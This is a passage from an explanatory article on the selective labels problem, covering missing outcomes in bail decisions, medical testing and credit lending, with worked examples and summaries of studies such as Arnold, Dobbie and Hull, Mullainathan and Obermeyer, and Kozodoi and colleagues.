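A wrong decision is either releasing someone who fails or detaining someone who wouldn't have. Let F be the unknown number in each half who would fail if released. The other 1,000 − F wouldn't, so the judge without the score wrongly detained 1,000 − F − 640 people and made 520 − F mistakes in total. By the same calculation, the judge with the score made 480 − F mistakes, so the score prevented 40 mistakes, whatever F is. D'Amour credits this work with clarifying and improving the heuristics used under selective labels.

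In the trial, the score did not make judges' cash bail decisions more accurate, and decisions based on the score alone were generally worse than the judges' decisions. This undercuts any general claim that risk scores beat judges, but it doesn't directly contradict the New York results. The Public Safety Assessment is a simple points system, far cruder than Kleinberg and colleagues' model, and the trial covered a different court. Cash bail differs from detention, since a defendant who can pay goes home. The trial also tested how decisions change when a judge sees the score and is free to ignore it, which the New York study could only simulate.

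### Judges who rank defendants differently

Suppose three judges each hear 1,000 randomly assigned cases.

| Judge | Released | Failed | Failure rate among released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 700 | 182 | 26% |
| Middling | 800 | 232 | 29% |
| Lenient | 900 | 288 | 32% |

The lenient judge released 100 more people than the middling one and had 56 more failures. The defendants on whom they disagree fail 56% of the time if the lenient judge would release everyone the middling judge would, plus 100 others. Economists call this condition monotonicity. If the two judges disagree about who is dangerous, the lenient judge also detains some people the middling one would release. The 56 is then the number of failures among people only the lenient judge would release, minus the number among people only the middling judge would release.

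*Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design* uses an invented example about legal liability to show how badly this can mislead. Three judges each hear 1,000 cases, 600 involving people who were negligent and 400 involving people who were careful.

| Judge | Negligent people found liable | Careful people found liable | Share found liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 570 | 20 | 59% |
| 2 | 420 | 120 | 54% |
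| 3 | 330 | 180 | 51% |

Judge 1 is the most accurate and wrongly penalises by far the fewest careful people, even though she looks the harshest. Suppose, as in the paper's example, that being found liable makes a careful person 10 percentage points more likely to be negligent in future. Suppose also, for simplicity, that it has no effect on negligent people. Judge 1 makes 80 more findings of liability than judge 3 but wrongly penalises 160 fewer careful people, so her group later commits 16 fewer negligent acts. A researcher who divides 16 by 80 will conclude that each finding prevents 0.2 negligent acts, but in this example no finding prevents any.

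Bail judges surely differ in accuracy as well as leniency, so estimates about the marginal defendant may be wrong. This is less of a problem for contraction, which compares outcomes for two random groups of defendants and doesn't require knowing which individuals the stricter judge would have released.

### Extrapolating to a judge who releases everyone

In the table of bail judges, the failure rate among released defendants rises by 3 percentage points for every 10-point rise in the release rate. If the pattern continues, a judge who released all 1,000 defendants would see 35% fail. Because defendants are assigned to judges at random, that would also be the rate at which defendants in general would fail if released, P(Y(1) = 1), which no court observes.

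The lenient judge's records show that the overall rate is between 28.8% and 38.8%, depending on how many of the 100 people she detained would have failed. Extrapolation gives 35%, which assumes that 62 of them would have. If the line bends upwards near the end, because even very lenient judges detain the few defendants who are clearly going to flee, the true rate could be 37% or 38%. The line's shape affects the estimate less when the most lenient judge releases a larger share of defendants.

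Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2021), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, used this approach on 595,186 New York cases heard by 268 judges between November 2008 and November 2013. They imagine a "supremely lenient" judge who releases nearly everyone, and estimate her results by extrapolating from real judges with high release rates. It helps that some New York judges released at least 85% of defendants. The method doesn't assume that judges rank defendants in the same order, but it requires the fitted line to be accurate close to full release.

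They estimated that 34.6% of white defendants and 43.6% of Black defendants would commit misconduct if released, meaning they would miss court or be arrested for a new crime. In a closely related sample from the same years, the rates among defendants whom judges released were 27% and 34%. New York judges released 76% of white defendants and 69% of Black defendants, so the estimates imply that about 59% of jailed white defendants and 65% of jailed Black defendants would have committed misconduct. On average, the people judges jailed were about twice as likely to commit misconduct if released as the people they did release, though judges may still forecast badly in borderline cases.

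These comparisons depend on cases being randomly assigned to judges. New York's judges work particular shifts in particular courts, so Arnold and colleagues compared judges only within the same court and period, and found that defendants' recorded characteristics were balanced across judges within these groups. This can't prove that unrecorded characteristics were balanced too, but a clerk who assigned cases based on something not in the file would probably have upset the balance of recorded characteristics as well. The method also requires that judges affect misconduct only through release. That assumption would fail if lenient judges set different bail conditions, since, as Liu and colleagues note, money bail gives a defendant a financial reason to come to court.

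### Measuring discrimination when outcomes are missing

Arnold and colleagues say that an algorithm discriminates if it recommends release at different rates for white and Black defendants with the same misconduct potential, Y(1). Measuring this requires only two unobserved averages for each race, not each person's Y(1): the share of defendants who would commit misconduct, and the share whom the algorithm would release and who would commit misconduct. Both can be extrapolated across judges in the same way.

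They tested a gradient boosted model that followed Kleinberg and colleagues' approach and did not use race. The share of defendants whom the algorithm would release and who would commit misconduct was 22.6% for white defendants and 21.3% for Black defendants. Dividing these shares by each group's misconduct rate shows that, among defendants who would commit misconduct, the algorithm would release 65% of white defendants (0.226/0.346) and 49% of Black defendants (0.213/0.436).

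Among people who would not commit misconduct, the gap was only about 2 percentage points and was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The algorithm was set to release 73% of defendants, the same share as the city. Averaged over both groups, its recommended release rate was 7.9 points higher for white defendants than for Black defendants with the same misconduct potential. The raw gap was 10.4 points, so differences in risk explain only about a quarter of it. A simpler regression model gave a 6.7-point gap.

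Selective labels hid much of the misconduct risk of both races, but correcting for them changed the gap between the races little. The gap was 1.2 points smaller when calculated only among released defendants, a difference at the edge of statistical significance.

### Correcting the algorithm itself

Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024) then built a better algorithm in *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, using linear models, which give each input a fixed weight and add up the results. A linear model can be fitted to the whole population even when many individual outcomes are missing, because its best weights depend only on averages, such as the average of misconduct multiplied by prior convictions. Extrapolation across judges can supply those averages.

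In such a model, discrimination can also be broken down by input. Suppose that among people equally likely to commit misconduct, Black defendants have on average half a prior conviction more than white defendants, perhaps because police have watched them more closely. If the model adds 4 points of risk per conviction, this input gives Black defendants an average of 2 extra points even though they are no more likely to commit misconduct. Subtracting half a conviction from each Black defendant's count before training, and adjusting every other input by its own gap, removes the discrimination. Among people equally likely to commit misconduct, the adjusted inputs have no racial gap on average, so the predictions of any linear model trained on them have none either.

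The researchers compared three models using 12 inputs common in American risk assessments. The racial gap here is in risk scores, not release rates.

| Model | Racial gap in risk score | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on released defendants | 2.5 points | 0.24 |
| Corrected for missing outcomes | little changed | about 12.5% lower |
| Corrected, with adjusted inputs | zero by construction | 12.1% lower |

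Nearly all of the gain in accuracy comes from correcting for selection, and removing the racial gap then reduces it only slightly. Arnold and colleagues call the combination a rare "free lunch". However, the conventional model scored about 0.24 across the whole population, no better than giving every defendant the overall misconduct rate of roughly 40%. The accuracy figures also come from the extrapolated averages, not from observed outcomes for jailed defendants, so an error in the extrapolation would affect both the model and its score.

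The results held up when the researchers changed the extrapolation method or predicted only missed court dates or only rearrests. When they adjusted the inputs using only released defendants, the remaining discrimination was small and statistically insignificant, which is useful for courts where cases aren't randomly assigned to judges. The published version, *Building Nondiscriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2025), has the same conclusions about fairness and accuracy.

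It is unclear whether an American court could use such a model. Conventional scores may expose a court to claims of disparate impact, because they treat equally risky people differently by race. The corrected model avoids this by using each defendant's race, which may expose the court to a claim of disparate treatment instead.

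## Medical triage and patients who are never tested

Medical researchers have two main ways to handle missing test results. They can estimate the results from the patients whom doctors did test, or they can look at a later outcome that hospitals record for everyone, such as readmission, because an untested patient who has the disease may be back in hospital a month later.

### Correcting the accuracy of a score

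Suppose a risk score flags 200 of 1,000 patients, and doctors then choose whom to send for the definitive test.

| | Patients | Tested | Ill among tested | Estimated ill among all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 200 | 180 | 90 | 100 |
| Not flagged | 800 | 80 | 4 | 40 |

A score's sensitivity is the share of ill patients it flags. Among tested patients, it is 90/94, or 96%. But doctors tested 90% of flagged patients and only 10% of the others, so this calculation leaves out most of the ill patients the score missed.

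Begg and Greenes' correction takes the rate of illness among tested patients in each group, flagged and unflagged, and applies it to everyone in that group. Half of the tested flagged patients were ill, as was one in twenty of the tested unflagged patients, so the correction estimates that 100 of all 200 flagged patients and 40 of all 800 unflagged patients were ill. Sensitivity falls to 100/140, or 71%, while specificity, the share of healthy patients whom the score leaves unflagged, rises from 76/166 (46%) to 760/860 (88%). The method amounts to inverse-probability weighting, with each tested unflagged patient counting ten times.

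The correction assumes that outcomes are missing at random given the score, meaning tested and untested patients with the same result are equally likely to be ill. This is doubtful for the 80 unflagged patients who were tested, because doctors usually have a reason for testing someone with a reassuring score. If only 1% of the 720 untested, unflagged patients were ill, the sensitivity would be about 90%. With no assumption about untested patients, it could be anywhere from 11% to 96%.

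The corrected figure also depends on very few people. If two of the 80 had been ill instead of four, it would be 83%. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives a real example, a 435-person study of a self-collected swab test for cervical cancer. The study reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%, but one missed case would have lowered it to 70%. In simulated screening studies of 5,000 people with 10% tested, the true area under the ROC curve was 0.75, but the middle 95% of corrected estimates ran from 0.577 to 0.860. The correction was much steadier in a study of 14,273 heart patients, where 32 tested patients had the disease despite a negative scan.

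Researchers sometimes use a different check for patients who don't get the definitive test. In a study of lung scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, 131 patients had normal or near-normal scans. Only 57 of them had angiography, the definitive test. For the other 74, the investigators relied on follow-up that showed no evidence of a clot. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns that using a better check for positive results than for negative ones makes a test look more accurate than it is. For example, a small clot might dissolve without anyone noticing, and the study would then count the scan as correct.

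### Later heart problems as a substitute for the missing test

Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, used follow-up to study whether doctors test the right people for heart attacks. They studied 246,265 emergency visits to a large American hospital between 2010 and 2015. After 2.9% of visits, doctors ordered cardiac catheterisation or a stress test, which monitors the heart while it works harder. Of the tested patients, 14.6% then had a stent or bypass, which they counted as a positive result. They trained a model to predict a positive result from 16,405 recorded characteristics.

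Finding wasted tests requires only the tested patients' records. On average, testing cost $89,714 per year of life saved, well below the $150,000 that analysts often treat as acceptable. But the cost was about $1.35 million in the fifth of tested patients with the lowest predicted risk, compared with $46,017 in the highest fifth. The researchers concluded that 62% of tests cost more than $150,000 per year of life saved.

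Finding patients whom doctors should have tested is harder. Doctors tested only 38.3% of the highest-risk group, but they may have seen something reassuring in the others that the model couldn't use. The model's predictions were clearly too high for untested patients. They implied 2,738 positive results among the high-risk untested patients in the evaluation data, where doctors had found only 266 positives. When the researchers added electrocardiograms for the patients who had them, the predicted risk fell for every one of the highest-risk untested patients.

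For untested patients, Mullainathan and Obermeyer counted major adverse cardiac events in the 30 days after each visit instead of filling in the missing test results. These events were a delayed diagnosis of a blockage with heart damage, a dangerous heart rhythm, or death. Under clinical rules, doctors should consider a test when the risk of such an event exceeds 2%. The rate among all eligible untested patients was 1.1%, so testing everyone would make no sense. But the rate was 15.6% in the highest of ten risk groups, which contained 0.15% of untested patients, and 6.8% in the next group. These rates should have been low if doctors had skipped the patients because they knew them to be safe.

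Doctors who recognised the danger but judged a patient too frail for treatment would normally still have ordered an electrocardiogram, or a blood test for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. Among the highest-risk untested patients, 4.3% of those without an electrocardiogram and 6.6% of those without a troponin test had an adverse event. Both rates are above 2%, so frailty can't explain all of the missed testing.

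The researchers also used differences between shifts, much as the bail studies used differences between judges. A patient's arrival time determines which triage staff see them, and staff on some shifts send more patients for testing. The comparison controlled for the hour, the day of the week and predicted risk, and patients' recorded characteristics were largely balanced across shifts. On average, arriving on a high-testing shift made no measurable difference to health. Among the highest-risk fifth of patients, however, the one-year death rate was 2.6 percentage points (34%) lower on the highest-testing shifts than on the lowest.

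That effect is surprisingly large. For example, a high-risk patient arriving on a Monday evening had a 16.8% chance of being tested on the lowest-testing shifts and a 19.9% chance on the highest. If shifts differed by only those 3.1 points, more than eight in ten of the extra tests would have had to save a life to produce that effect. In a second model, the testing rate for these patients was 32.3% in the top quarter of shifts, against an average of 18.1%. This wider variation makes the effect easier to believe. Shifts that test more may also provide better care in other ways. Mullainathan and Obermeyer reply that better care in general would also have helped patients who were not at high risk of a blockage.

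They estimate that the missed tests amount to between 15.6% and 99.5% of the number doctors now perform. The lower figure counts only the highest-risk fifth of patients, where the shift comparison found fewer deaths. The higher figure assumes that untested patients would benefit as much as tested patients with the same predicted risk. The lower figure deserves more trust because this is close to the missing-at-random assumption, which the rest of the study avoids. In a national sample of 4.4 million emergency visits by Medicare patients, they classed 52.6% of tests as wasteful and estimated that missed tests were at least 17.9% of the number performed.

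### What a substitute outcome can get wrong

A later cardiac event is an imperfect sign of a missed blockage. Some people with a blockage have no event within 30 days, and others die of something else. Apart from deaths, the hospital recorded events only when patients returned to the same health system. If poorer patients more often go elsewhere, their risk will be underestimated.

Testing can also affect the substitute outcome. A patient who is in hospital for a heart test is more likely to leave with a heart diagnosis, so a shift that tests more patients could appear to cause heart disease. Mullainathan and Obermeyer reduced this problem in the shift comparison by counting diagnosed events only from day 31 onwards.

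More data does not remove errors like these, because they don't cancel out. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* notes that analysts often assume a proxy differs from the true outcome by random noise, although research on arrests and actual offending, among other cases, suggests the difference is not random.

### Diseases that the input doesn't show

Schubert and colleagues, whose electrocardiogram models did worse than chance on untested patients, suggest predicting a different outcome. They call an outcome recoverable if it can be inferred from the model's input. Acute coronary syndrome is only partly recoverable from an electrocardiogram. One form, a type of heart attack called STEMI, produces a characteristic pattern. Another form, unstable angina, in which blood flow to the heart falls without detectable muscle damage, can leave the trace normal.

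The researchers ran a simulation in which 70% of ill patients had a form of illness that the trace didn't show, and varied how selectively doctors tested. As testing moved from random to fully targeted, the area under the curve among untested patients fell below 0.5 a little over halfway through that range and ended at 0.38. With fully targeted testing, the ranking reversed once invisible cases made up about 35% to 40% of all illness. Neither selective testing nor invisible disease caused a reversal on its own.

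They also tried to repair the simulated model by weighting. The table shows averages over ten repetitions, all measured among untested patients.

| How the model was trained | Area under the curve | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.378 | 0.325 |
| Weighted by testing probability given the trace | 0.378 | 0.325 |
| Weighted by true testing probability, including symptoms | 0.638 | 0.183 |
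| Trained only on the visible form of the disease | 0.638 | 0.214 |

Weighting by the trace alone changed nothing, because the distortion came from symptoms that the trace doesn't contain. The third method worked but needs information that hospital data would often lack. The fourth ranks patients equally well and needs only labels that separate the forms of the disease, but it underestimates patients' total risk because it leaves out the invisible cases.

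Schubert and colleagues trained models on electrocardiograms of catheterised patients at a hospital in Chongqing, China, then applied them to 65,854 visits by untested patients at an American emergency department. A model trained on heart attacks with a fully or almost fully blocked artery ranked patients well by their risk of later cardiac events, with an area under the curve of 0.709. The event rate rose from 2.7% in the lowest tenth of its scores to 30.5% in the highest. A model trained on unstable angina scored 0.310, and the event rate fell from 34.3% in the lowest tenth to 5.7% in the highest. A model trained on acute coronary syndrome, which includes both conditions, scored 0.517, barely better than guessing.

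The angina result is weaker evidence for the theory than it looks. In the Chongqing training data, the counts of the three diagnoses (two kinds of heart attack and unstable angina) add up to the count for the whole syndrome, so no trace was labelled with more than one. Every heart attack was therefore a negative example for the angina model, which would have learned to give heart attacks low scores even if doctors had tested at random. Adverse cardiac events also include damage to the heart muscle, which favours models trained on heart attacks. The models trained on stents and bypasses also did worse than chance, and the problem with negative examples doesn't apply to them.

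### Recording untested patients as healthy

Many medical models have no missing labels in their training data because developers count untested patients as healthy. For example, developers often define sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, by laboratory results, so a patient without those tests is negative by definition. Developers label untested patients this way because a model trained only on tested patients may apply to only a small share of the hospital's patients.

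*Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (Chang, Sjoding and Wiens, 2022) examines when recording untested patients as healthy makes a model less accurate for some groups than others. As with the clerk's zeros for detained defendants, a group that doctors rarely test can look healthier than a group at lower risk. If doctors test sicker kinds of patient at least as often as healthier ones, the recorded rates are still too low but in the right order.

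In the researchers' simulations, undertesting the higher-risk group widened the gap in accuracy between groups. Undertesting the lower-risk group had little effect because that group had few ill patients to miss, and the area under the curve differed between groups by at most 0.01. Gaps also appeared when the same symptoms indicated different risks in the two groups and doctors applied one standard to both.

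Chang and colleagues then compared testing rates in MIMIC-IV, a widely used set of hospital records, across 337,630 admissions of white patients and 80,293 of Black patients. Black patients had the lower rate for every common test where the rates differed significantly, including blood counts, blood cultures and chest X-rays. The comparison didn't adjust for how ill the patients were. According to the University of Michigan's *Accounting for bias in medical data*, a later study adjusted for age, sex, complaints and triage score, and found testing rates up to 4.5% higher for white patients.

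One alternative is to train only on tested patients. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) notes that a model trained this way could still estimate the true risk. This holds if outcomes are missing at random.

### A model that looks worse because it works

Selective testing also distorts the scores hospitals use to judge their models. Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen (2022), in *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates*, simulated a model that output each patient's exact risk and correctly classified 75% of ill patients and 75% of healthy patients. When doctors mostly tested borderline patients, both figures appeared to be 63%. When doctors mostly tested the clear cases, both appeared to be 85%. Weighting by the correct testing probabilities restored both figures to 75% in each case.

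Corbin and colleagues considered a model that flags laboratory tests as unnecessary when their results are predictable. If doctors act on these flags, they stop ordering the tests whose results the model predicts best, so only results that are harder to predict remain in the records. In simulations with Stanford hospital data on three common blood tests, the area under the curve that a hospital would observe was up to 20% below the true value. This could lead the hospital to withdraw a model that was working.

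The proposed remedy is to withhold a small share of the alerts at random. If the software withholds 5% of alerts, the results of those tests each count 20 times, and the results of tests that triggered no alert count once. In the simulation, this recovered the model's true performance. The hospital knows the 5% exactly because its software made the random choice, so it doesn't have to guess why doctors ignored some alerts. Patients would have a few unnecessary blood draws. A hospital could not use the remedy as freely where going without a test is dangerous.

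### Using the known prevalence of a disease

Public health agencies often know how common a disease is, even when a hospital doesn't know which of its untested patients have it. Balachandar, Garg and Pierson (2024), in *Domain Constraints Improve Risk Prediction When Outcome Data Is Missing*, used this kind of overall rate to estimate breast cancer risk for 54,746 younger women in UK Biobank, a large British health study. Over ten years, 51% of the women had a mammogram, and 3% of those women had a cancer diagnosis. Without assumptions about the untested women, the overall rate could be anywhere from about 1.5% to 50.5%. The researchers set it at 2%, based on published statistics. This implies a rate of about 1% among untested women, since 0.51 × 3% + 0.49 × 1% ≈ 2%.

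The average doesn't show which untested women are at risk, so the researchers modelled each woman's risk as a weighted sum of her recorded features plus an unrecorded part, Z. Her chance of being tested rises with her risk, and some features can also raise or lower that chance directly. As a second constraint, the researchers assumed that certain features, such as height, affect a woman's chance of a mammogram only through her risk of cancer. If taller women have both more cancer and more mammograms, the model can use the two differences to estimate how strongly testing responds to risk. The researchers did not make this assumption for age, genetic risk, race or deprivation, which could plausibly affect testing in other ways.

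Among tested women, 6.0% of those in the highest fifth of estimated risk were diagnosed with cancer, compared with 1.8% in the lowest fifth. Among untested women who came back for a later visit, the cancer rates in the follow-up period were 4.1% and 1.6%. The area under the curve was 0.63 in both groups, about what established breast cancer models achieve. The researchers also kept family history out of the model. Of the women with the highest estimated Z (unrecorded information), 15.6% had a family history of breast cancer, compared with 7.5% of those with the lowest, so the estimate reflected a real factor that the model had not been given.

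The prevalence constraint mattered most for age. Without it, the model estimated that cancer risk first rises with age and then falls, which contradicts medical evidence. Britain invites women for routine screening from the age of 50, so younger women who have mammograms are unusually likely for their age to have cancer. The unconstrained model applied their high risk to untested women of the same age. The constraint prevented this by limiting how many untested women the model could estimate to have the disease.

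The method depends on an accurate prevalence figure. If the true rate in this group were 3% instead of 2%, the implied rate among untested women would be about 3% instead of 1%. Volunteers for a health study may well differ from the general population, so published statistics could be wrong for them. The follow-up check also covers only the untested women who returned, and they may differ from those who didn't.

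### Treated patients who look safe

These methods deal with missing results, but treatment can also make high-risk patients look low-risk in the records, as in the hospital warning system example. Mullainathan and Obermeyer looked for missed heart attacks only among untested patients, who had not received stents that might have prevented later events. Schubert and colleagues caution that events among catheterised patients may partly reflect the treatment they received.

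In the best-known case, researchers in the 1990s trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. One model learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die than others. Rich Caruana and colleagues explained in 2015 that hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment lowered their death rate below that of other patients. The recorded deaths were accurate, and almost every patient had a label. But a hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have withdrawn the intensive care that lowered the death rate of patients with asthma.

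Intensive care affects the label's value, so neither more complete follow-up nor Begg and Greenes' correction would fix the problem. The hospital needs to know how likely a patient with asthma is to die without intensive care. It can learn that only from similar patients who didn't receive such care, and hospitals have good reason not to withhold it from many patients.

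## Lending and applicants who are refused

A lender learns that it approved a bad borrower when the borrower defaults, but it never finds out which of the applicants it refused would have repaid. Suppose a lender makes a profit on any group of applicants in which at least 70% repay. It tries each new group with ten loans and keeps lending if seven or more borrowers repay. In a group whose true repayment rate is 80%, there is about a 12% chance that six or fewer of the ten repay. The lender then stops lending to the group, so it gets no further records that could show the first ten results were bad luck.

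If a group's true repayment rate is 60%, there is a 38% chance that seven or more of ten borrowers repay, but only about a 2.5% chance that 70 or more of a hundred do. A lender is therefore more likely to overestimate the rate at first, and corrects the mistake as it keeps lending to the group and sees more borrowers repay or default.

If the lender tries 50 good groups and 50 bad ones, it will refuse about 6 of the good groups and lend to about 19 of the bad ones. Some years later it will have dropped nearly all of the 19, but it will still refuse the 6, along with any good groups it dropped after a later run of defaults. Almost all the remaining errors are then refusals, none of which appear in the loan records.

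These errors affect groups with few past loans the most. With a hundred trial loans instead of ten, the chance of wrongly dropping a group that repays 80% of the time is below 1%.

Helmbold, Littlestone and Long studied this kind of learning in a 2000 paper called *Apple Tasting*. A learner accepts or rejects each apple in a series and finds out whether it was good only by accepting it, so the learner never discovers that it rejected a good one. In a 2018 paper on predicting reoffending, Ensign and colleagues reduced their problem to apple tasting by assuming that a person's recorded features fully determine the outcome. Lending is harder because borrowers with identical files can behave differently, so even ten loans to such borrowers can give a misleading estimate of how often they repay.

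### Retraining on approved loans

Lenders usually update a scoring model by retraining it on the loans they approved with the previous version. Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues simulated one round of this in *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (2019), using American credit scores from 300 to 820. A new bank needs 70% of its borrowers to repay. It starts by lending only above some cut-off score, fits a model to the results, and then lends to anyone whose predicted repayment rate exceeds 70%. When the starting cut-off was 650 or higher, the decisions were essentially useless, even with 10,000 simulated applicants. More lenient cut-offs could lead to nearly optimal decisions.

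They also proved that a bank can stay stuck with a cut-off that is too strict, however often it retrains its model. This happens if the training method changes the model only when the model misclassifies a training case, and the model classifies every approved loan correctly. Retraining then leaves the model unchanged, so the bank keeps refusing applicants it would have refused at the start. More data therefore need not help, but perfect classification is an extreme condition. Real lenders see some defaults among approved loans, and many models extrapolate to applicants below the cut-off, sometimes well.

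*Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) reports another simulation, in which a lender approved the applicants with the lowest predicted risk in each of 500 rounds and retrained its model on all the loans approved so far. The model improved as the data grew. But averaged over the simulation, the default rate among the applicants it would approve was about 6 percentage points higher than for a model trained on all applicants.

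When the researchers tested the model on past approved applicants, it seemed to select borrowers with a default rate of about 1.4%. Among new applicants, the rate for those it selected was about 21%, which the lender would not have noticed from the test on past applicants.

Valdrighi and colleagues constructed a more extreme failure. In their example every applicant would repay, and the model has no effect on anyone's behaviour. Applicants come in two types, with x = 1 for 10% of them and x = −1 for the other 90%. The model has a single parameter θ, between 0 and some maximum B, and predicts a repayment probability of

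1/(1 + e^(−θx)).

Raising θ therefore raises the prediction for one type and lowers it for the other. The lender approves anyone with a prediction of at least 50%. If the lender could see every outcome, its best choice would be θ = 0, which predicts 50% for everyone. This is a poor forecast, but any higher θ would make the forecasts for the larger type worse.

If the lender starts with θ slightly above zero, it approves only the x = 1 applicants, who all repay. Retraining on those loans favours the highest possible prediction for x = 1, so θ jumps to B in one round, as far from the right model as the range allows. If B is 5, the model predicts a 99.3% chance of repayment for x = 1 applicants and 0.7% for the other type, though both always repay. Its average log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, is 0.007 on approved loans and about 4.5 across all applicants.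 At θ = 0, the average across all applicants would be 0.69.

The example depends on a very crude model that can't raise its forecast for everyone at once. It proves that retraining can go as wrong as possible without any influence on label values, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

### Training for the worst case

Valdrighi and colleagues propose using the recorded outcomes of approved applicants and preparing for the worst about the others. The lender needs a lowest and a highest plausible repayment rate, l and u, for each refused applicant. The expected loss on an applicant changes in a straight line with the repayment rate, so the worst case is always at one of the two limits. The training objective for a refused applicant is

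loss if she defaults + log(e^(lΔ) + e^(uΔ)),

where Δ is the loss if she repays minus the loss if she defaults. The logarithm is a smooth substitute for the larger of lΔ and uΔ, and is always somewhat above it.

For an applicant whose repayment rate is between 20% and 50%, this term is lowest when the model predicts about 36%. If the lender knows nothing about the rate, the limits are 0% and 100%, and the term is lowest at 50%. A refused applicant can therefore move the model away from extreme predictions that nobody has tested.

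To narrow the limits, the lender assumes that similar applicants have similar repayment rates. For example, suppose applicants with a score of 60 repay 70% of the time, and the rate changes by at most one percentage point per point of score. Applicants with a score of 50 must then repay between 60% and 80% of the time. The limits widen as an applicant's score gets further from those of approved applicants.

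The guarantee limits how far the model can end up from the stable model that retraining with every label would reach. Suppose each round of full-label retraining would at least halve that distance, and the missing labels shift each round's result by at most 0.1. In the long run, even in the worst case, the model stays within 0.1/(1 − 0.5) = 0.2 of the stable one. It may keep moving inside that range, since the researchers did not prove that it settles.

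The worst-case method was tested in a simulated lending market based on American credit scores, with 100,000 applicants in each of 400 rounds. Lending decisions changed applicants' scores, but applicants with the same score kept the same chance of repaying. The method performed very similarly to retraining with every label. Training on approved loans alone ended further from the stable model, and adding approved loans from earlier rounds made almost no difference. A doubly robust estimator diverged, probably because strict cut-offs leave no overlap between the scores of approved and refused applicants.

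The method also relies on a figure for how fast repayment rates change between similar applicants, which can't be estimated from approved loans. In this simulation a rough figure was enough. Average loss stayed at 0.336 when the researchers set it 50% too high or too low. When they estimated it from 2,000 applicants accepted at random, they got 0.287 instead of the true value of 0.15, but loss rose by only 0.001. Accepting applicants at random still meant lending to some people the lender would have refused.

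### Guessing the outcomes of refused applicants

Lenders usually deal with the missing outcomes of refused applicants through reject inference, a group of methods that fill in those outcomes or adjust for them without changing who is refused.

- The simplest labels every refused applicant as a default.
- Hard cut-off augmentation trains a model on approved loans, uses it to score the refused applicants, and labels those above a chosen risk as defaults and the rest as repayments.
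- Parcelling sorts refused applicants into bands by score and assigns defaults at random within each band. The lender can set the default rate in a band higher than the rate among approved applicants with similar scores.
- Reweighting gives more weight to approved applicants who resemble refused ones, as in off-policy correction.
- Bureau-based labelling uses credit bureau information about refused applicants. *Deep Generative Models for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* warns that buying such information can be unrealistic for some lenders.

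Some lenders also use versions of Heckman's model, which try to account for unrecorded information.

A model's predictions about refused applicants add no new information about whether they would repay, so a second model trained on those predictions may repeat the first model's errors. Parcelling can correct for refused applicants being riskier than their files suggest, but only if the lender already has a good idea of how much riskier they are.

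The obvious way to test each method is on applicants whom the lender accepted at random. Kozodoi pointed out in 2019 that such a sample is very expensive, and few studies have had one. Most earlier studies tested their methods only on applicants approved in the usual way.

Kozodoi and colleagues had a random sample from Monedo, which made small loans in Spain. Monedo approved 1,967 applications at random, including many it would normally have refused. In this sample, 66% of borrowers fell at least three months behind on payments, compared with 39% of those Monedo approved in the usual way.

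These figures also give a rough estimate of how many refused applicants would have defaulted. Monedo normally accepted 20% to 40% of applicants, so if the random sample represents the same population, between 73% and 84% of those refused would have defaulted. At a 30% acceptance rate, for example, the figure is (66% − 0.3 × 39%)/0.7, or about 78%. Most refusals were therefore right, but roughly one in five refused applicants would have repaid.

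The researchers trained models with each method and tested them on the random sample. The default rates below are averages over policies that would approve the safest 20% to 40% of applicants.

| Training method | Area under the ROC curve | Default rate among those approved |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore refused applicants | 0.798 | 23.9% |
| Label all of them as defaults | 0.668 | 31.4% |
| Bureau-based labels | 0.798 | 25.1% |
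| Hard cut-off augmentation | 0.803 | 24.6% |
| Two-step Heckman model | 0.803 | 23.8% |
| Parcelling | 0.804 | 24.0% |
| Reweighting | 0.804 | 23.5% |
| Bias-aware self-learning | 0.817 | 22.1% |

Most of the established methods made little difference, and labelling every refused applicant as a default was much worse than doing nothing. The researchers' own method, bias-aware self-learning, performed best. It first discards refused applicants who are very different from approved ones or very similar to them. A simple model then labels only the cases where its predictions are most extreme, adding more defaults than repayments. A stronger model trains on the enlarged data. The process repeats until estimated performance stops improving.

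With this method, about 18 fewer borrowers would default per 1,000 loans than with a model that ignores refused applicants. The researchers valued the gain at $2.97 per loan, assuming an average loan of $375 and a loss of half the amount due on each default. They took the loan size and interest rate from American consumer lending, so the dollar figure may not apply to Monedo.

Monedo's approval process was fully automated, so unrecorded information probably had little influence on its decisions. That may be why the Heckman model added so little. In the researchers' simulations, the Heckman model outperformed their own method once staff overrode more than about 20% of the scoring model's decisions. The methods might therefore rank differently at a bank whose loan officers use a lot of discretion.

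Refused applicants were more useful for testing a model than for training it. In what the researchers call Bayesian evaluation, the lender uses its existing scores to estimate each refused applicant's probability of default, draws a random outcome with that probability, and measures the new model's performance on all applicants together. It repeats this many times and averages the results. Estimates of the area under the ROC curve were typically off by 0.011, compared with 0.123 when the researchers tested only on approved applicants. Using the better estimates to choose an acceptance rate was worth $29.27 per loan under the same assumptions. The method depends on the existing scores, which worked well at Monedo, but a lender can't confirm that its own are good enough without lending to some applicants it would otherwise refuse.

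### Accepting some applicants at random

When a lender accepts some applicants by a random draw, inverse-probability weighting becomes reliable, because the lender knows the exact probability of observing each applicant's outcome and unrecorded information does not affect the draw.

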